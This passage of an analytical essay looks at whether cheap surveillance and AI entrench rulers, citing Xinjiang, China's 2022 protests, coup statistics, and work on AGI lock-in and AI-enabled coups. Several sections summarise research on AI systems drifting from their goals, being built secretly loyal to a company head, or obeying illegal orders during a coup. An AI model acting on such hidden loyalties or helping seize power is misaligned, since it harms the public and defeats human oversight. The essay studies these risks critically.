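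A ruler who does not care about innocent people could punish everyone on the list without checking who is an organiser. Most people on the list are harmless, so punishing them all would be unjust, but it would hardly weaken deterrence. An organiser has a 99 percent chance of being on the list and a harmless person has a 1 percent chance, so staying out of politics is still by far the safer choice.

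The Chinese authorities detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang from 2017. Police there used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to choose people to investigate. Early versions wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and according to Ryan and colleagues, police had orders to follow the system without question.

Even this ruler has some reasons to care about errors. If each of the 100,000 wrongly punished people has ten close friends and relatives, up to a million people have a new grievance, and some of them may become more willing to protest. The program would also wrongly flag people who keep the ruler in power, including 1,000 officers in a loyal security force of 100,000. Jailing them would threaten his rule much more than jailing 1,000 harmless students, so he will probably want careful checks for the officers and none for the students.

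Errors matter less when punishments are milder. A phone call or a visit from the police takes little effort and may be enough to keep someone at home. DW's *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* quotes Lokman Tsui of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, who points out that phone location data can be wrong, but this hardly matters to police who want to intimidate protesters rather than convict them.

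### China in late 2022

Tsui was talking about the largest recent failure of Chinese surveillance to prevent protest. By November 2022 the government had enforced strict COVID-19 lockdowns for almost three years, and people in many cities had to scan a health code on their phones to enter public places. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Over the next few days crowds protested in cities across the country, often holding blank sheets of paper. Some protesters called for the Communist Party's leader, Xi Jinping, to resign.

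The police had most of the tools that the studies of facial recognition describe, but those tools work best against organisers, and the protests had few organisers to arrest in advance. Almost everyone had lived through the lockdowns, and people heard about the fire at about the same time. Many of the protesters had probably never protested before, so the police would have found little warning in their records.

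Surveillance was much more useful after the protests. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who gave protesters free advice, told AFP, in a report carried by Mizzima, that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou seemed to have used very advanced methods to find people. Police may have used phone location data in Beijing, and appeared to rely on cameras and facial recognition elsewhere. Wang told DW that most of the people police summoned did not yet face legal risks, but that officers had told them not to join such protests again.

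The protests soon died down, and on 7 December the government abandoned the policy that had provoked them. The lockdowns were also expensive and failing to contain the virus, so the protests may only have hastened the lockdowns' end. But the government chose to give in to the protesters' demand even though it could identify them individually.

PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* treats China as perhaps the strongest test of whether AI helps authoritarian rulers, and argues that autocracies "are not simply collecting a dividend". 吳 (2026), in *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*, reports that Freedom House counted 948 protests there between July and September 2026, despite heavier censorship. Workers led 44 percent of them and homeowners 27 percent. Protests over land seizures and forced relocation increased about fivefold between 2023 and 2025.

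Most of these people wanted their wages, a finished flat or fair compensation. The police can usually identify a building worker who climbs onto a roof to demand his pay, since he wants his employer to know who he is. Even if the government identified and arrested everyone like him, it would still have to deal with the unpaid wages.

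## Arguments about whether cheaper information makes power harder to end

Most dictators who lose power lose it to people on their own side, not to protesters. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left under their country's own rules. More than two-thirds fell to coups, in which soldiers or other insiders seize power. Svolik supplied the counts in the table below, but not the judgements in the last column.

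| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Would knowing more have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | A lot, if the leader still had loyal troops to stop it |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Somewhat, mainly against organisers |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | A little; he could avoid votes he would lose, but not the pressure |
| Assassination | 20 | Somewhat, though less against a killer acting alone |
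| Foreign intervention | 16 | A little; he could avoid some wars but would have no larger army |

Coups depend most on the ruler's ignorance because plotters have to recruit. If they approach ten officers and the ruler has a 5 percent chance of learning of each approach, he discovers about 40 percent of such plots. If a program that reads officers' messages and tracks their meetings raises that chance to 30 percent, he discovers about 97 percent. Plotters who respond by approaching only three officers still face a 66 percent chance of exposure, and they can count on far fewer troops.

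The ruler also has to trust whoever runs the program. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee at dinner.

Preventing coups would keep individual dictators in office longer, but their subjects would lose less than one might infer from the numbers. A coup often replaces one small group with another, and the public has no say in either.

Surveillance could also make whole regimes last longer without making them permanent. Suppose a hypothetical regime has a 5 percent chance of falling each year, with 3 percentage points coming from coups, 1 from uprisings, and 1 from war and all other causes. It would last 20 years on average. If surveillance prevented four-fifths of the coups and uprisings, the yearly risk would drop to 1.8 percent and the average would rise to about 56 years. But to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the regime would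 need a yearly risk below 0.07 percent. Surveillance could not lower the risk that far, because the 1 percent risk from war and other causes does not depend on information.

### Succession and the example of other countries

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter he summarised for Econlib (2005), asked whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life, were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity", because the next leader may not want to continue the last one's policies.

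Rival countries make the problem of succession worse. To keep up with them, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, where they can see that people live better. Caplan therefore thinks the greatest dangers are technology that helps solve the succession problem and movement towards world government, which would leave no outside world for comparison.

Choosing a successor is partly a problem of information. An ambitious official who has lost faith in the system has good reason to hide it until he is in charge, and a leader who could read his private messages might choose a different heir. But people also change their minds after they are promoted, and a new leader who does so already controls the surveillance that could have exposed him.

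Whether succession ends regimes is less clear. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. The party that ruled China under Mao still rules it. Caplan could fairly answer that the party stopped being totalitarian, but the Chinese still could not vote it out. Succession seems to affect how harshly a regime rules more than whether its subjects can get rid of it.

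Longer lives might not keep most dictators in power much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. The gain could be very uneven, though. If eight dictators out of ten fall early for other reasons and the other two each gain 20 years, the average gain is four years. Those two had already dealt with every other threat to their rule, so their subjects are the ones who most depend on old age to end it.

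### Institutions that keep the same goals

Finnveden and colleagues make a much bolder claim than Caplan. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursues the same goals for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They do not argue that anyone will build such an institution, and some of the goals they have in mind are good, such as keeping decisions democratic.

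Such an institution would have to remember its goals, keep its staff loyal to them, and defend itself. Remembering the goals is the easiest of these tasks. Computers can keep copies of the same data in many places and correct random errors by comparing them. The institution could also store a complete AI system that understands the goals. When a new kind of question came up, it could start a fresh copy of that system and ask it, whereas the people who wrote a constitution can't be consulted after they die.

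Keeping AI systems loyal is harder, because they might gradually change their aims as they learn about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to an earlier state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and having copies vote on important decisions. If each of five copies independently has a 1 percent chance of drifting from its original goals, the chance that at least three drift is about 1 in 100,000. But copies of one system that read the same arguments may all drift for the same reason, and then five votes are no safer than one. Finnveden and colleagues also propose giving each copy the arguments in a different order, but this would not fix a flaw that every copy had from the start.

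Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this step than about the other two. It depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, which nobody has fully solved. They expect that if people keep building more capable systems without solving it, those systems will end up in charge rather than the dictator.

For defence, they assume that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically, so it could afford to have an AI system watch each person constantly. They estimate that in 2022 it cost $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000. A hundredfold fall in price, which is within the range they give for past decades, would reduce this to $880.

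Yet they doubt it would need to watch people so closely. It would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and perhaps from leaving to settle in space. It could probably let them say what they liked, because its essential supporters would be AI systems that nobody could talk into rebelling. Cheap information matters less to this institution than to a present-day dictator, who must worry about what his subjects think because he depends on some of them.

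### Coups that need few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a nearer danger. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused an outcry, and Nixon resigned the next year.

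A ruler whose staff were AI systems might never face such a refusal. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an army hurries to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then follow illegal orders in some situations, including orders that help with a coup.

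The head of an AI company could also make a system secretly loyal to himself. Each system could then build the next with the same loyalty, until the army unknowingly deployed one. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons, break into computers and plan its way to power. A few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could stop the rest of the army from intervening.

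These scenarios rely mainly on replacing people with machines, which is a separate advantage from having better information. Suppose a ruler needs 900 officers to hold the capital against a crowd. He has 1,000, but 200 of them will refuse to fire. If he does not know this, he gives the order and falls. With perfect surveillance, he would know that only 800 are reliable and could avoid giving the order, but he still could not hold the capital. Machines that do the work of 100 officers would let him hold it, even if he never found out who the 200 were.

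Replacing taxpayers would have a similar effect. Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of this work, strikes and emigration would hurt a ruler much less. Past rulers who lived on income from mines and royal estates were in a similar position, and they tended to be more autocratic.

How soon any of this could happen depends on which jobs machines can take over. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it would require machines far more capable than those of the time. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but they accept that robots must improve significantly to match people at every physical task. Officials who work at computers will therefore probably be easier to replace than soldiers, and a ruler who has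 replaced only those officials can still lose power to his army.

Even machines that seem loyal are risky for a dictator, because the people who build, repair and update them could secretly program them to obey someone else. Robot guards programmed this way could remove him faster than any human conspiracy. To reduce the risk, he might keep some human soldiers or buy from several suppliers, which would leave other people with some power over him.

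Davidson and colleagues recommend similar precautions for democracies. They want independent audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers of military AI, and a rule that nobody may direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a post about their report on the forum LessWrong, commented that leaders who fear such a coup might install their own allies at AI companies. This is a real problem because some of the safeguards rely on government oversight, and the head of state is one of the people they are meant to restrain. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but expect some to survive.

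*Here Are The Pathways*, another LessWrong post, calls the danger convincing but notes that little empirical work supports it. There is good evidence about past coups, but the evidence that AI could replace the people they needed is mostly extrapolated from how fast AI has improved.

### Why mistakes in the state's favour last longer

A coup happens quickly, but a democracy can also give its officials more and more information about citizens over many years without anyone having chosen that result. Alston and Carugati offer a theory of how this happens. They define opacity as how much of people's lives the state cannot see in practice. A society's opacity is its position on a scale from legibility to privacy. Law is only one influence on opacity, so a country with weak privacy laws but widespread encryption may be as opaque as one with stronger laws and less encryption.

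Alston and Carugati think open political debate should set the balance between opacity and the state's access to information. A state needs information to tax and protect people, but it also needs their trust, which it can lose by watching them too closely. Citizens disagree about the right balance, though most want some of both. But the state is responsible for protecting privacy, and its police, prosecutors and tax officials all gain when people have less of it.

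Courts and legislatures do restrain them, sometimes too much and sometimes too little. Alston and Carugati's central claim is that these two kinds of mistake do not last equally long. If a ruling protects privacy more than the public wants, officials can press for a new law or find another way to collect the data. A ruling that protects it too little is harder to put right, for three reasons:

- **Time.** Officials act on the information while the case or bill is pending, and a later ruling rarely reopens those decisions.
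- **Reach.** New rules usually limit what officials may collect next, but leave them with what they already have.
- **Containment.** Other agencies may already have access. According to a recent lawsuit, police in Oregon let federal immigration authorities search state databases for years, despite a state law meant to limit such cooperation.

The US government's collection of phone records illustrates the delay. Congress passed the relevant law in October 2001, and by 2006 the government was using it to collect call records in bulk. The public found out about the programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. By then a secret court had renewed it more than thirty times. In 2015 Congress replaced it with a narrower programme, which still produced over 434 million records in 2018.

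Courts' mistakes can add up to a permanent loss of opacity even when judges are not biased in either direction. Suppose a country starts with 100 points of opacity, and each new surveillance technology removes 10. Eight years later, a court tries to restore all 10, but it restores 14 half the time and only 6 the other half. If officials always win back the extra 4 points and citizens never recover the missing 4, the country permanently loses an average of 2 points per technology.

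Faster technological change reduces opacity further in two ways. If a new technology arrives every two years instead of every ten, the permanent loss rises from 2 points a decade to 10. The courts also have four technologies waiting for a ruling at any time, instead of at most one, which keeps opacity another 40 points lower.

Flock Safety, a company founded in 2017, has installed about 90,000 licence-plate readers across some 6,000 American municipalities. The readers record around 20 billion readings a month. The first comprehensive state law on such readers, in Oregon, took effect only in March 2026.

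Alston and Carugati are not entirely consistent about the effect of speed. They write that the drift would be tolerable and largely self-correcting if technology advanced at a constant pace. But if mistakes in the state's favour persist, opacity keeps falling whatever the pace of technology, as it does in the example.

Their claim that gains in privacy are easy to reverse is also doubtful. Since 2013, end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, has spread to most people's everyday communications. American officials have pressed for a way around it for years, but Congress has not passed a law requiring one. Leading cryptographers agree that companies cannot give the government access without making everyone's messages less secure. West Germany's 1983 census ruling has also lasted.

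Alston and Carugati partly allow for this by treating privacy technology as a special case, since citizens can adopt it without waiting for a court. Governments can still act against the people who make it. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, software that hides who is paying whom in cryptocurrency. A court ruled against the sanctions in 2024, but in August 2025 a jury convicted one of the founders on one charge.

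Newer methods could reduce the conflict between privacy and legibility. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, a benefit applicant could prove that their income is below the limit without revealing the amount. Alston and Carugati warn that such checks may seem so harmless that governments start demanding proof of things they did not check before.

Knowing more about citizens does not by itself entrench a government, because voters can still remove one that holds their location records. The danger is that a worse government will inherit those records, as the German occupiers inherited the Dutch population register. Alston and Carugati argue that excessive surveillance weakens the state, citing research showing that people who feel watched censor themselves and withdraw from public life. That is bad for a democracy but might suit a dictator, so their argument is less reassuring if a worse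 government takes over.

### Companies that gain faster than governments

Samuel Hammond, an economist, expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, he argues that companies adopt AI faster than governments do, and that constitutional rights restrain governments more than companies. He imagines a nearly perfect lie detector. American police could not make a suspect take the test, because the Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. But an employer could secretly run the detector on a video of a job interview, and a law against this would be very hard to enforce.

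In the third Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond describes what he thinks would happen if the US government barely changed. By the early 2030s, tax revenue is falling as income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants devise complicated partnerships. Lawsuits written with AI overwhelm the courts, and regulators cannot keep track of the economy. People buy security, schooling and dispute resolution from private companies instead. In the 2040s, the United States survives as a patchwork of small jurisdictions, while some stronger states have become police states.

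The IRS already audits very few large partnerships, mainly because it lost staff and money, not because AI accounting made them harder to audit. France's quick search for swimming pools suggests that governments are not always slow.

Hammond's historical evidence also fits his conclusion poorly. He cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US government between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines reached new areas, politicians could monitor distant officials more easily, and the federal bureaucracy grew. This supports his view that the cost of monitoring affects the size of governments, but in this case cheaper monitoring made the government bigger.

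The argument also assumes that the state can't obtain what companies learn. Alston and Carugati report that US immigration authorities have built a system largely from purchased records, including drivers' locations in cities where about 75 percent of the population lives. Utility records can locate three in four adults. A government does not have to keep up with companies if it can buy what they know. A weaker state also does not necessarily make people freer. Hammond points out that people who dislike a private organisation's rules can move, quit or leave, but this protects them only if they have somewhere better to go.

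Hammond now gives the opposite danger more weight. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could produce either a despotic state, through surveillance and control, or an absent one, which loses legitimacy to private actors equipped with AGI. The first Foundation for American Innovation essay had already described both outcomes, so this is mostly a change of emphasis.

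Bullock and colleagues build on an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) measures the strength of each over time. In its results, Britain and the United States end inside the corridor, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, in both cases with the state too powerful.

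These results closely match Acemoglu and Robinson's descriptions, but a language model was probably trained on those descriptions, so the match is weak confirmation. In the paper, Congo's state also grows stronger under Mobutu and then collapses around independence in 1960, but Mobutu did not take power until 1965. China and Iran left the corridor through revolutions, not because their rulers had suddenly learned more about the countries.

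*Before Leviathan Wakes*, a 2026 essay from the same institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, is more hopeful about a smaller state. Its author, a near-libertarian, thinks AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new kinds of society possible. Replacing officials with AI could therefore free people from the state or let a ruler govern without relying on officials, depending on who controls the AI.

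### What citizens can do with the same tools

Citizens often ask the state to collect more information. Alston and Carugati mention alerts about abducted children, registers of sex offenders, and licence-plate readers used to find stolen cars. Good tax records also help the state pay for schools and roads. Italian voters seem to have rewarded mayors whose towns found many unregistered buildings.

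These benefits do not make a government easier to remove. An autocrat could use accurate records to run good hospitals, and his subjects might then have less reason to want him gone. In a democracy, the same records help voters get what they want only while voters can still replace the people who hold the records.

Citizens can also use machine learning to watch their rulers. A million pages of government contracts, at 500 words a page, come to about 650 million tokens. At the 2025 prices used earlier for reading private messages, a small language model could read them all for $65 and a large one for about $3,250, which a local newspaper could afford. Its reporters would still have to check whatever the model flagged, but they wouldn't have to read every page. Some governments, however, would have falsified the contracts.

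Getting the documents is much harder. A government can require companies to hand over data about citizens, while citizens usually depend on disclosure laws or leaks. American courts have sometimes made it harder for citizens to get information. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Amnesty International and others could not challenge a surveillance programme because they could not show that it would affect them, which the programme's secrecy made very hard to do. Companies have also used trade secrecy to keep the workings of their risk-scoring programs out of court.

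Public scrutiny can still work once people know what to look for. After journalists reported the scale of the licence-plate camera networks, residents objected, some municipalities refused or removed the cameras, and states began to regulate them. This didn't require advanced AI, but it did depend on councils having to answer to voters.

The Panama Papers had different political effects in Iceland and China. In 2016 journalists used software to search these 11.5 million leaked documents about offshore companies, some of which belonged to politicians or their relatives. Iceland's prime minister resigned within days, after large protests. The papers also named relatives of several Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping's brother-in-law, but Chinese censors removed discussion of the leak, and Xi stayed in office.
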